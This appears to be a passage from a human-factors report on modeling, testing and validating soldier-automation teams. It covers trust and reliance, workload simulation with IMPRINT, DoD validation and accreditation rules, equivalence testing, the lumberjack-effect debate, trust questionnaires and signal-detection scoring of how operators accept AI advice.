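An average effect from existing research can mislead if the conditions it depends on differ in the new system. In the Army's RoboLeader experiments, which Barnes and colleagues review, a software agent supervised several robots and a person supervised the agent. Short written explanations of the agent's suggestions made people less likely to follow bad ones, while superfluous information hurt performance. The results also varied with people's gaming experience, spatial ability and confidence in their own attention. A model with an arrow from "explanation" to "better decisions" therefore needs to record how long the explanation is and who is reading it.

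Automation's effect on workload depends particularly on conditions. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that partly automated cars left drivers with a poor level of workload in some studies and made little difference in others. In aviation, part of the problem is timing. *Human Sergeants, Robot Soldiers* (Barnett and Holmquist, 2001) notes that flight-management computers help most during cruise, when pilots have little to do. During approach, air traffic control keeps changing the route, and pilots have to reprogram the computer on top of their other work.

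The two researchers used such findings to anticipate trouble with the robotic units the Army was then planning. For example, automation might help a soldier on a quiet road but add work during an ambush. They admitted that extrapolating to an unfinished design was difficult, and used the aviation record as a source of questions for new experiments. This was sensible because pilots train for years on one type of aircraft and usually have a second pilot to check them, while a soldier with a new robot may have neither advantage.

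### Linking trust to reliance

Modelers often start the causal diagram from Lee and See (2004). *Trust in automation* reviews research on trust between people, within organizations and in machines, and arranges it as a loop. Information about the machine shapes the operator's beliefs, which shape trust. Trust influences what the operator intends to do, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. A display then shows what the machine does, which gives the operator new information.

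Other influences act at different stages. Gossip and reputation affect beliefs, so a gunner may distrust software before using it. Later, the operator weighs workload along with trust when forming an intention, and a lack of time can then keep the operator from carrying it out. This helps explain why experiments on trust and reliance can seem to conflict. The same level of trust can produce different behavior if one research team gives people plenty of time and another rushes them.

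The loop can also sustain misplaced trust. In the earlier example, with 50 wrong labels in every 1,000, a gunner who checks every label finds 45 mistakes. One who checks a fifth of the labels finds 9, and may conclude that the software is very good and check even less. Distrust can persist too, because a gunner who turns the software off never sees it label anything correctly.

Lee and See describe three ways in which an operator's trust can fail to match a machine's capabilities. Poor calibration means that the operator trusts the machine too much or too little. With poor resolution, the operator's trust hardly changes even when the machine gets much better or worse. With poor specificity, the operator does not distinguish between the machine's functions, or between its performance now and at other times. One officer whom Huang and colleagues interviewed gave a clear example of poor specificity,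 saying that if part of the information from a computer system proved confusing or wrong, officers would turn off or ignore the entire source. A model that treated trust in the robot's driving as separate from trust in its target recognition would have mispredicted these officers' behavior.

The loop is a very useful guide to possible causes, but it is less useful for prediction because it can explain almost anything after the event. A modeler can cite workload when a gunner trusts the software but overrides it, and time pressure when a gunner distrusts it but complies. To test the loop, someone has to specify beforehand how much time pressure or workload breaks the link between trust and reliance.

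### A worked derivation: the SAT model

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model is an example of how researchers derive predictions from theories like these. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory proposed it in 2014 to decide what a robot or software agent should show its operator. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) explains the reasoning behind the model and applies it to a small robotic vehicle that travels with a squad on foot.

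Chen's team started from Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, which has three levels: perception, understanding and anticipation. The team reasoned that if operators need to perceive, understand and anticipate what happens in the world, they need to do the same for the robot. To decide what belonged at each level, the team used a scheme for building software agents that divides an agent's workings into beliefs, desires and intentions. It also used earlier research which found that trust depends on how well a machine performs, how it works and what people built it to do.

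**Level 1** shows the robot's current state, goals and plan, which helps the operator *perceive* what it is doing. In the agent scheme, these are its desires and intentions. A soldier might see that the robot is heading for a checkpoint by the eastern path.

**Level 2** adds the reasoning, including the terrain features that help or limit the robot. This corresponds to the agent's beliefs and is meant to help the operator *understand* the agent's choice. The display might show that mortars have just hit the western path and that a rock ledge protects the eastern one.

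**Level 3** adds what the robot expects to happen and how uncertain it is, so that the operator can *anticipate*. It might show an estimated arrival in six minutes and a 70% chance that the path is clear.

Boyce and colleagues predicted that awareness would improve with each added level of transparency, that trust would rise as transparency increased, and that workload would also rise because people would have more to read. They named the questionnaires and test questions that would show whether each prediction held. The awareness prediction soon failed in a simulation with 45 college students, where awareness scores did not differ significantly between the display groups.

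This might be partly because SAT's levels describe what is on the screen, whereas the Endsley levels they were derived from describe what is in the operator's mind. Information on the screen improves awareness only if the operator looks at it and understands it, which takes time. A soldier watching for an ambush may take in less from three levels of information than from one.

The prediction that transparency raises trust also departs from its source. The first point in Lee and See's design advice, as Boyce and colleagues summarize it, is that appropriate trust matters more than higher trust. A soldier who assumed the robot was certain that the path was clear should trust it less after seeing that its confidence is only 70%. A prediction closer to the theory would be that transparency raises trust when the robot is right and lowers it when the robot is wrong. A researcher who tested only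 for an increase could mistake overtrust for success.

Boyce's team predicted that transparency would increase workload, though the theory was also consistent with a decrease. A display that explains the robot's detour takes effort to read but saves the soldier the effort of working out the reason. Committing to a direction made the prediction useful, because almost any result would be consistent with "transparency will affect workload."

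One such prediction might be that gunners who have just seen 200 correct labels will check fewer than half of the next 50 when the commander is busy, but at least 80% when the commander is free to help. This specifies the gunners' recent experience, the conditions, the behavior and the amount. If the gunners check 70% in both cases, the model is wrong.

### Measures for the combat-vehicle crew

Huang and colleagues similarly developed their taxonomy into a causal framework for whole crews. Its inputs include the soldiers' skills, the robots' abilities, the terrain and the enemy. These affect how the crew communicates and coordinates, which affects four "team states": situation awareness, trust, workload and resilience. The states influence results such as subtasks completed, casualties and ammunition left. Effects can also go the other way, for example when an overworked crew stops talking.

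The researchers then looked for ways to measure each state without interrupting the crew, mostly using data a vehicle could record. Radio logs record who talks to whom and how often, which may reveal that one person has become a bottleneck. A robot's logs record how often its operator takes manual control, a possible sign of low trust. The team rated each measure by whether its data were likely to be available and what the measure would add, and said it had not yet validated the measures.

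The team's main hypotheses need more work than its measures do. One is that "effective" interaction among the crew will be associated with "desirable" team states, but the team also proposed to infer those states from the interactions. If researchers use the same radio log to score both communication and trust, the two scores may agree only because they come from the same log. A fair test would need a separate measure of communication, trust, or both.

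The resilience measure shows how easy it is to make mistakes at this stage. It is the time between recognizing a problem and carrying out a new plan, as a percentage of the length of the whole event. If a crew notices a lost camera 20 seconds into a 200-second event and has a workaround running at 80 seconds, it scores 30. A lower score should mean more resilience, as the report says when it introduces the formula, but an invented example two pages later treats the higher score as more resilient.

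One of the team's proposed models gives each of the four states a weight and adds them together. This treats their effects as independent, a common shortcut when each effect comes from a different experiment. Suppose a gunner normally checks 80% of labels. In one experiment, high trust lowers this by 30 points, and in another, heavy workload does the same. Adding the effects gives 20%. But perhaps both lead people to skip the same checks, the slow ones that require a second screen, and a gunner facing both might still check 50%. With 50 wrong labels in every 1,000, the gunner would miss 41 mistakes when checking 20% of labels and about 28 when checking 50%. Only an experiment that varies trust and workload together can show which estimate is closer.

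### Putting numbers into a model

Diagrams can predict the direction of an effect, but a designer choosing a crew size needs numerical estimates. The Army usually uses the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool (IMPRINT), which the Army Research Laboratory developed. It represents a mission as a network of tasks. For each task, the analyst enters how long it takes, how much that varies, how often people get it wrong, and what happens next if they do. The program then simulates the mission repeatedly, drawing different task times and errors for each run.

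The analyst also rates each task's demands on four channels: visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor (movements such as steering). The traditional ratings run from 0 to 7. When tasks overlap, the program adds the ratings in each channel, and a total above 7 suggests overload. The channels are kept separate because people can often listen while steering but can't read two screens at once.

In an invented example, an operator supervises two robots searching a wood. Robot A drives itself while the operator steers Robot B around a fallen tree. Robot A sounds an alert because it may have found a person, and the operator stops watching Robot A's route in order to judge the image.

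| Activity | Visual | Auditory | Cognitive | Psychomotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching Robot A drive itself | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Steering Robot B | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total before the alert** | **6** | **0** | **4** | **4** |
| Judging Robot A's alert | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total after the alert** (steering and judging) | **8** | **2** | **8** | **6** |

The operator copes until the alert, which overloads the visual and cognitive channels. The average across the four channels is only 6, so it would not show this overload.

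Suppose that Robot B needs 30 seconds of steering every five minutes, and that Robot A sounds an alert every ten minutes that takes 12 seconds to judge. The operator is busy only about 12% of the time. Steering takes up 10% of the time, so if alerts come at random, about 5 of the 48 in an eight-hour shift will arrive while the operator is steering. If people misjudge 5% of alerts normally and 25% when overloaded, the model predicts about 3.4 mistakes per shift, more than a third of them from those 5 alerts.

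The prediction depends heavily on the alerts being random, and they may not be. Dense undergrowth might trap Robot B and confuse Robot A's camera at the same time. If half the alerts come during steering, the number of mistakes rises to about 7, although neither robot needs more total attention. Here again, treating related events as independent makes the system look safer than it is.

A simpler method uses "neglect time," which is how long a robot can operate without attention. Robot B runs alone for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, so one operator could in theory look after ten such robots in turn. Barnes and colleagues caution that such figures are useful only if the operator can predict when each robot will need help, which is often impossible in combat. If all ten robots met the enemy at once, the operator could not attend to them in turn.

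The simulation's inputs come from the same imperfect sources as the diagram. Huang and colleagues note that analysts can base the values on data from similar systems or on expert ratings, and that building a model takes time, data and experience with the program. Task times are fairly easy to measure with a stopwatch, but the 25% error rate under overload is much harder to find, and in the example it accounts for most of the difference between a good shift and a bad one. The analyst also has to decide whether an overloaded operator will attempt both jobs, postpone one or forget one.

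Other modelers use equations that describe how trust, awareness and workload change together over time. In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) built such a model from five years of literature. They ran it on a hypothetical operation in which an AI system helps a planner weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and concluded that the model was effective. But the run shows only what follows from the equations and the starting values, not what a real planner would do.

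One of the equations also seems to have a sign error. It describes how workload changes, and the authors say one term represents the relief people get from handing work to the AI. As printed, the equation subtracts the share of work people still do by hand, so giving the AI more to do makes workload climb faster. A reader can find this mistake because the model is written as equations. A diagram would hide it by showing only an arrow from "AI authority" to "workload."

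### Model, test, model again

Army Research Laboratory analysts deal with uncertain inputs through a cycle called model-test-model. They first use IMPRINT to model soldiers working with a system that is still a concept, and look for points where the soldiers may struggle. Experiments and field tests then focus on these points. The analysts use the results to correct the model, and can then apply it to the next version of the system. They followed this approach through laboratory and field tests in an Army research program on soldiers and robots.

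Based on the first model, the testers in the example would make alerts arrive while the operator is steering. A two-hour trial would produce only about one such alert by chance. Suppose the testers arrange twenty and find that operators stop Robot B, deal with the alert and then return to steering, without making more mistakes. The analysts should then replace the model's overload error with a delay. The revised model might predict that adding a third robot would cause few extra mistakes but make the search 15 minutes longer, and the next test could check that.

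Testers can begin before anyone has built a robot. Barnett and Holmquist pointed out in 2001 that operators who control robots through a screen might not notice whether the machines are real or simulated. Simulation lets designers study the operator while the controls, alerts and crew size are still easy to change. It works less well for effects it leaves out, such as the motion sickness that Huang and colleagues expected when soldiers steer one vehicle while riding in another.

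The cycle can also narrow what testers look for. If the model predicts that overload is the danger, they will arrange busy periods and may never discover that operators miss alerts after three quiet hours. It is therefore worth also testing some conditions that the model predicts are safe. Analysts also need fresh data after each correction. If they adjust the 25% error rate until the model matches one group of soldiers, that match does not show how well the model will predict the next group.

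## What it takes to validate such a model

Suppose analysts have built an interaction model of the gunner at the bridge. It predicts what share of the software's labels a gunner will check, given how many correct labels the gunner has just seen and whether the commander is free to help. The analysts tell the program manager that the model is "valid." They could mean that the code has no mistakes, that their way of counting checks is sound, that real gunners behave as predicted, or even that the vehicle is ready for soldiers. Each claim needs its own evidence because any of them can be true while another is false.

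### Four claims that people confuse

**The software runs the model correctly.** The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) calls this verification, which it defines as determining that a model accurately represents its developer's description and specifications. Analysts can verify the gunner model without involving any gunners, by working out a few cases by hand and comparing the results with the program's output. Verification should catch faults like the apparent sign error in Maathuis and Cools's workload equation.

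A program can work exactly as its designers intended and still predict people's behavior incorrectly. It can also predict correctly by accident. For example, if the designers assumed half the true effect of fatigue and a coding mistake doubled it, the predictions would match the behavior of real gunners, and fixing the bug would make the predictions wrong.

**The measure records the behavior it is meant to record.** Suppose the vehicle's log counts a label as checked whenever the gunner opens the raw radar picture. The model predicts that gunners will check 80% of labels, and the log shows 80%. If many gunners open the picture out of habit and close it without reading it, the model has predicted how often they open the picture, not how often they check labels. Testers could discover this by planting wrong labels and seeing whether the gunners who open the picture notice them.

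The department defines validation as finding the degree to which a model accurately represents the real world, judged by its intended use. Validating a model that predicts behavior therefore means measuring its error and deciding whether that error is small enough for the purpose. A model that is off by ten percentage points may be good enough to choose between two screen layouts but too rough to decide whether the vehicle needs a third crew member.

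**The system is fit to field.** This is a claim about the vehicle and its crew. A model might be excellent because it correctly predicts that gunners will miss 40 of every 50 wrong labels, but that miss rate would be a strong reason not to field the vehicle. If the model is poor because gunners catch far more mistakes than the analysts expected, the vehicle could still be fit to field.

Machine-learning engineers use "validation" differently. In the Department of Defense manual on AI-enabled systems, a "validation dataset" comes from the same population as the training data, and developers use it to adjust the AI model's settings. The department's simulation manual, issued the day the AI manual took effect, forbids testers from validating a model with data used to create, fit or train it. An AI developer's "validation" result would therefore not count as validation of an interaction model.

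### Accreditation

Accreditation is the Pentagon's official certification, based on evidence from verification and validation, that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose. The intended-use statement has to describe the problem, how people will apply the model and what kind of output they need. If an official accredits the gunner model for comparing screen layouts, that accreditation doesn't cover using the model to set crew size, and it doesn't approve the vehicle.

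Each service has the final say on whether shared, general-purpose models represent its forces accurately. The Army would therefore be the final judge of such a model of Army gunners, whom it knows best, but it is also buying the vehicle.

Stricter rules apply when a program seeks to use simulated results in place of live data required for an operational test. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets out these rules, which also cover simulators with real people at the controls. The service's operational test agency decides whether to accredit the model. It must write down its acceptance criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate. It can't accredit the model until verification and validation are complete for the conditions of its intended use.

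Programs often want to use a model where they have no live data. The manual sometimes lets them extrapolate from physical laws or other well-established knowledge if they understand the model's limits and quantify the uncertainty. This helps more with modeling a missile than a gunner, because engineers know how drag changes with altitude. Nobody has an equally dependable law for how a gunner's checking of the automation changes between a two-hour trial and the third week of guard duty. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that the department's models and measures of human-autonomy teaming are "not yet comprehensive or mature."

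### Setting up a predictive test

To test the gunner model fairly, analysts must write down its predictions before any gunner takes part. For example, it might predict that gunners will check 45% of labels when the commander is busy and 85% when the commander is free. The analysts must also state how far off these figures can be before the model is no longer useful.

That limit should depend on the decision the model will inform. With the earlier figures (50 wrong labels per 1,000 tracks, nine in ten caught when checked), a difference of ten percentage points in the checking rate changes the number of uncaught mistakes by 4.5 per 1,000 tracks. If the program can tolerate an error of that size when it plans crews and training, ten points is a reasonable limit. Analysts who choose the limit after seeing the results can always set it just above whatever error they found.

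Next, the testers need people and scenarios that the analysts did not use to build the model. In a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, researchers calibrated a task-network model, the same general kind as IMPRINT, with data from people who used paper procedures. They then changed the model to reflect what they expected from computerized procedures and compared its predictions with separate data from the computerized conditions. Both sets of data came from one university experiment, so the study tested the model on a new kind of procedure more than on a new population.

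How well a model predicts depends heavily on how much the test differs from the data used to build it. It is fairly easy to predict the next 50 labels for gunners whose habits the analysts have already recorded. It is harder to predict labels for gunners from another unit, and harder still if they are also guarding a different valley with different aircraft.

The model should also have to beat a simple rival. Here the rival might be that gunners check 65% of labels whatever the commander is doing, a figure taken from an earlier exercise. Suppose the new gunners check 60% when the commander is busy and 70% when the commander is free:

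| Condition | Interaction model | Simple rival | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander busy | 45% | 65% | 60% |
| Commander free | 85% | 65% | 70% |
| Error in each condition | 15 points | 5 points | |

The model correctly predicted that a free commander leads to more checking, so it would have passed a test of the effect's direction alone. But it exaggerated the effect so much that a planner would have made better estimates without it.

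Modelers often report the correlation between predicted and observed results, which can hide this kind of error. Suppose a model predicts that gunners will take 2, 3 and 4 seconds to override a wrong label with three different screen designs, and they actually take 6, 9 and 12 seconds. The correlation is a perfect 1.0, but the gunner has only eight seconds, so two of the designs would be too slow. A high correlation can also easily arise by chance with only three conditions. Two unrelated sets of three numbers, drawn at random from bell curves, will correlate at 0.97 or higher about 8% of the time.

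### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

Suppose a model predicts that gunners will need an average of 5 seconds to override a wrong label. Testers time six gunners overriding one label each and find an average of 6.5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. A t-test gives a p-value of 0.13, above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the testers report "no significant difference" between the predicted and measured times.

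But the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from 4.4 to 8.6 seconds, so the data are compatible both with the model and with gunners who are on average too late to stop the missile. The t-test rejects the prediction only if there is enough evidence against it, and six gunners provide very little evidence. An inaccurate model is therefore more likely to pass this test when fewer people take part.

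An equivalence test assumes that the model's prediction is off by more than a set margin unless the data show otherwise. The testers choose the margin first. With a margin of one second around a prediction of 5 seconds, a true average between 4 and 6 seconds would count as agreement. They then run two one-sided tests, one to check whether the data rule out an average of 6 seconds or more, and the other to check whether they rule out 4 seconds or less. The model passes only if the data rule out both. With a 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to fall between 4 and 6 seconds.

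The interval for the six gunners runs from 4.9 to 8.1 seconds, so the model does not pass. But part of the interval lies within the margin, so the testers can't yet rule the model out either. If the whole interval had been above 6 seconds, they could have concluded that the prediction was wrong by more than the program allowed.

With a large sample, the two kinds of test can conflict in the other direction. Suppose 80 gunners average 5.5 seconds, again with a standard deviation of 2. The t-test now shows a significant difference (p = 0.03), but the 90% interval runs from 5.1 to 5.9 seconds, so the model passes the equivalence test. The model's prediction is slightly wrong, but the error is too small to affect the decision.

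Even if the prediction were exactly right, the testers would need about 36 gunners for the model to have an 80% chance of passing. The Department of Defense manual on simulation tells programs to work out the sample size in advance through a power analysis or a similar calculation.

Matching the average time is also not enough when rare delays cause deaths. If gunners' times follow a bell curve around 5 seconds with a standard deviation of 2, about 7% of gunners will take longer than 8 seconds. The model should therefore predict the share of gunners who respond too late, and testers should count how many do.

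### When no crew fails

Suppose the testers run 120 trials in which the crew has to step in, and every crew does so in time. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If it were 2.5%, the chance of 120 trials without a failure would be 0.975¹²⁰, or about 5%, so 2.5% is roughly the highest plausible rate. In general, after *n* independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

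Trials by the same crew are not independent, however. A crew that checks carefully in one trial will probably check carefully in the next, so its tenth trial adds less information than a first trial by a new crew. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (trials per crew − 1) × within-crew correlation

The correlation is 0 if trials by the same crew are no more alike than trials by different crews, and 1 if each crew always does the same thing. Suppose 12 crews each did 10 trials and the correlation is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 120 trials count as about 43 independent trials. The upper bound rises from about 2.5% to about 7%.

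The formula also shows how to spend a limited test budget. All the tests in this table assume a correlation of 0.2 and no failures:

| Test | Total trials | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 crews, 10 trials each | 120 | 43 | 7% |
| 12 crews, 20 trials each | 240 | 50 | 6% |
| 24 crews, 5 trials each | 120 | 67 | 4.5% |
| 24 crews, 10 trials each | 240 | 86 | 3.5% |

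Doubling the number of crews halves the upper bound on the failure rate, but doubling the trials per crew barely lowers it. With only 12 crews, even an unlimited number of trials would count as no more than 60 independent trials, for a bound of 5%. To show that crews fail less than 1% of the time, testers would need the equivalent of about 300 independent trials. At 10 trials per crew, that would take 84 crews, far more than a small unit with a few prototypes can provide.

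The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and testers can't check it with a test that had no failures. Every crew has the same perfect score, so the results don't show how much crews differ. Testers have to take a figure from earlier tests or try several. With a correlation of 0.4, the bound would be about 11%.

These bounds also apply only to conditions like those in the test. The Department of Defense manual distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as samples accumulate, from systematic error, which does not. If all the crews knew that testers had planted wrong labels, they probably checked more than they would on an ordinary night, and testing another 70 crews who also knew would not correct that error.

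### Do experts show the trade-off?

Onnasch and colleagues found in a meta-analysis that more automation improves routine performance but worsens recovery from failures, a trade-off researchers call the lumberjack effect. Most of the evidence came from students, so a model based on it might not predict how trained crews behave with realistic equipment.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied the question with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews carried out procedures manually and with a computerized aid at three degrees of automation, and had to deal with a pressure-relief valve that failed to close. Contrary to the pattern in the meta-analysis, awareness scores rose with the degree of automation, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on how well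 crews handled the failure.

They concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier article, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, had likewise questioned why design guidance relied on a model of "questionable predictive value."

Three researchers from the meta-analysis were among those who replied in the same issue of the journal. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is the degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued that the experiment had not tested the prediction, chiefly because the valve failed while the automation, a computerized aid, kept working. For the gunner, the equivalent would be a launcher that jams while the software still labels helicopters correctly, rather than software that mislabels one. More capable software might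 well help a crew deal with a jammed launcher.

This objection is strong but incomplete. Jamieson and Skraaning have since explained that the stuck valve kept the automation from moving to the next step of the procedure, so the crews did lose some of its help. But the experiment still provides little evidence about an aid that keeps giving wrong advice, as Patriot did.

Wickens and colleagues also disputed the measure of awareness. Operators had rated how important various plant readings were, and the critics thought these ratings partly measured general knowledge of the plant. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. If the critics are right, the experiment has a sound procedure for testing predictions but doesn't properly measure awareness.

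The critics had three further complaints. Eight crews might be too few to reveal a real difference in how they handled failures. The researchers had not measured routine performance, so they could not compare the gains from automation with its drawbacks. The operators had also reported more trouble staying "in the loop" at higher degrees of automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning discounted these reports because the performance measures showed no such effect.

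In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept their skeptical conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios, which raised the statistical power to 0.94, and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance. The higher power makes it less likely that they missed a sizable effect, but a non-significant result does not show that any effect was too small to matter. Showing that would take an equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance, such as a ten-second delay in closing the valve.

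The small sample can't easily explain the awareness result, though, because the crews' scores changed significantly in the direction opposite to the prediction. Whether the result holds depends almost entirely on whether the questionnaire measured awareness. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that more automation always leaves experts less aware, but weak reason to tell an Army designer that crews will recover equally well from faulty software at any degree of automation. Wickens and colleagues accepted that the meta-analysis had lacked real operators in complex settings, and said the question was still open.

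### Refuting a model or narrowing its scope

A result can refute a model only if the model ruled it out beforehand. The prediction that more automation makes recovery worse rules out very little. Any slowdown supports it, however small, and its defenders can blame a missing effect on a small sample. Because it describes a tendency, a few crews who recover quickly do not contradict it. A prediction that crews will take at least ten seconds longer to recover with the most automated version of an aid is much easier to refute.

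Both sides would also need to agree in advance that the model covers the test. A test of the lumberjack effect would require the aid itself to fail, perhaps by skipping a step in the procedure, and an accepted measure of recovery. Suppose licensed crews used a basic and a highly automated version of the aid, and the 95% interval for the difference in recovery time ran from 4 seconds faster to 3 seconds slower with more automation. The prediction of a ten-second delay would be wrong for those crews and that task. If the interval ran from 5 seconds faster to 40 seconds slower, the test would not settle the dispute.

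Defenders could respond to a clear failure by narrowing the model's scope, for example to novices. This is legitimate if the new boundary leads to new predictions that could also fail. If expertise protects people from the trade-off, novices should show it in the same simulator, and experts should not show it even on a simple laboratory task. If task complexity matters instead, both groups should show the trade-off on the simple task and neither should show it in the simulator. The nuclear experiment can't separate these explanations because its crews were experts and its task was complex. If researchers draw a new boundary after every failure and never test it, the model will describe only the experiments that supported it.

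A study can also support one link in a model but not another. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students direct simulated air traffic with software that missed 6 of 30 conflicts between aircraft. For half the students, the software only highlighted possible conflicts, and for the other half, it resolved them automatically. As predicted, students with the more automated version were slower to resolve the conflicts it missed.

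Their predictions about the students' own state were less successful. In an earlier experiment with the same simulation and the more automated software, the researchers found no effect of workload on recovery, and students responded more slowly after their trust rose. This time, across both versions, students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload was above their own average, and more when their trust was above their own average. The two findings on trust don't strictly contradict each other, because one is about speed and the other is about accuracy. But a designer could not tell from them whether it would help for the software to hand back control whenever an operator reported unusually high trust.

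The lumberjack effect is therefore a good reason to compare at least two degrees of automation in the gunner's vehicle and to make the software fail in each. But a model built on the effect should not replace live crews when testers measure how long a trained gunner takes to recover from a failure.

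## Measuring trust, reliance, workload and situation awareness

After a two-hour trial with the gunner at the bridge, testers might have a trust questionnaire, a log of which recommendations the gunner followed, a workload rating and a situation awareness score. All four can look good even if the gunner accepted most of the software's mistakes. Each method measures something narrower than its name suggests, and testers can find some problems only by comparing the results.

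### Trust questionnaires

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) count more than 60 trust questionnaires for automation, robots and computers. The most popular is the Jian scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has 12 statements that people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system," and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable." In the original scoring, researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and add up all 12 ratings.

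People with very different opinions can get the same total score. A gunner who marks 4 for everything scores 48. Another gives the seven trust statements 38 points, an average of 5.4, and the five distrust statements 30 points, an average of 6. Reverse-scoring the distrust statements turns their 30 points into 10, so this gunner also scores 48. The first gunner has no strong view, while the second thinks the software is dependable but is also very wary of it.

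Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, analyzed 503 completed forms from six Army Research Laboratory studies. They found that trust and distrust were related but distinct, and recommended scoring them separately. The scoring method affected the result when they reanalyzed an experiment with 20 people. With a single total score, trust was significantly lower when participants had to fill in gaps in the software's reasoning than when the software did this itself. With separate scores, the drop in trust was only marginally significant, and distrust did not change significantly.

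The seven "trust" statements include "I am familiar with the system," so a gunner who has used bad software for a year gets a higher trust score for knowing it well. Wright and colleagues found that this item fitted poorly with the others and suggested rewording or removing it.

The scale is also more popular than its original evidence justifies. George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales credits the 2000 paper with 6 of 13 recommended steps. The paper did not define trust or report tests of reliability or validity. The researchers had people rate single words and then turned the words into statements, but it is unclear whether they tested the statements.

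Later research has filled some of these gaps. In two studies with 270 people each, *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) found that Jian scores were higher for better-performing or more honest systems and strongly predicted whether people said they would use them. But participants only read descriptions of the systems, and they reported their trust and intentions in the same survey. Stated intentions may not predict what the gunner would do with eight seconds to respond to an approaching aircraft.

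The same researchers produced a three-statement version for use during a task, when 12 questions would be too disruptive. Testers who shorten or reword a scale themselves can't assume that the original validation still applies. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) examines this problem for the Jian scale.

The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon. It has nine statements, also rated from 1 to 7. Four are about understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations," and five are about performance, such as "The system performs consistently." The understanding score can reveal that training has left soldiers confused, but it records how well they *think* they understand the system. A gunner who has never heard that radar clutter causes the software to make errors may still give the statement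 about limitations a 7.

Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, tested whether TOAST scores predicted behavior. In the study, 294 online participants sorted pictures of bullets and empty casings with a software helper that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. In the first round, scores fell for the less accurate helper and held steady for the more accurate one, so they reflected the helper's accuracy. In the second round, participants chose between the helper and manual sorting as the penalty for mistakes varied. Their final scores had almost no correlation (r = −0.03) with how strongly the penalty affected that choice. Participants had at most a dollar at stake, so the experiment is weak evidence about soldiers under fire, but it gives no support for using a TOAST score to predict reliance.

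### Scoring reliance on right and wrong advice

Reliance is easier to observe because a log can record every recommendation the operator accepts or rejects. The simplest summary is the agreement rate, the share of recommendations the operator follows, but it can be very misleading.

Suppose an aid labels 200 aircraft as hostile or friendly and gets 160 right and 40 wrong. The operator follows 152 of the right recommendations and 24 of the wrong ones:

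| | Followed | Overrode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Aid was wrong | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| **Total** | **176** | **24** | **200** |

The operator accepted 24 of the aid's 40 errors, or 60%, even though the overall agreement rate of 88% (176 out of 200) sounds reasonable for an aid that is right 80% of the time. With only two possible labels, overriding a wrong one always gives the right answer. The operator accepted 152 correct labels and overrode 16 wrong ones, so the team was correct 168 times. Its accuracy is 84%, compared with 80% for the aid alone.

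The operator therefore adds something, but it isn't clear from these figures whether the operator is poor at spotting errors or simply too willing to accept advice. Signal detection theory, which researchers first developed for tasks such as spotting blips on radar, separates the two. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI recommendations by treating the acceptance of right advice as a "hit" and the acceptance of wrong advice as a "false alarm." Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two rates after converting each to a position on a bell curve:

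d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = z(0.95) − z(0.60) = 1.645 − 0.253 ≈ 1.39

Here z(0.95) is the number of standard deviations above the average that leaves 95% of a normal curve below it. The theory assumes that each recommendation seems more or less plausible to the operator, who accepts any that seem plausible enough to pass a cutoff. A d′ of 1.39 means that right recommendations seem, on average, 1.39 standard deviations more plausible than wrong ones. A d′ of zero means that the operator can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

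Two other operators show what this adds:

| Operator | Right advice followed (of 160) | Wrong advice followed (of 40) | Agreement | Team accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 152 | 24 | 88% | 84% | 1.39 |
| Undiscriminating | 141 | 35 | 88% | 73% | 0.03 |
| Suspicious | 121 | 10 | 65.5% | 75.5% | 1.37 |

The undiscriminating operator agrees with the aid as often as the original operator does but overrides it almost at random, and the team performs worse than the aid alone. The suspicious operator tells correct advice from incorrect about as well as the original but has a much stricter cutoff for accepting it. This operator accepts far fewer errors but also rejects 39 correct recommendations.

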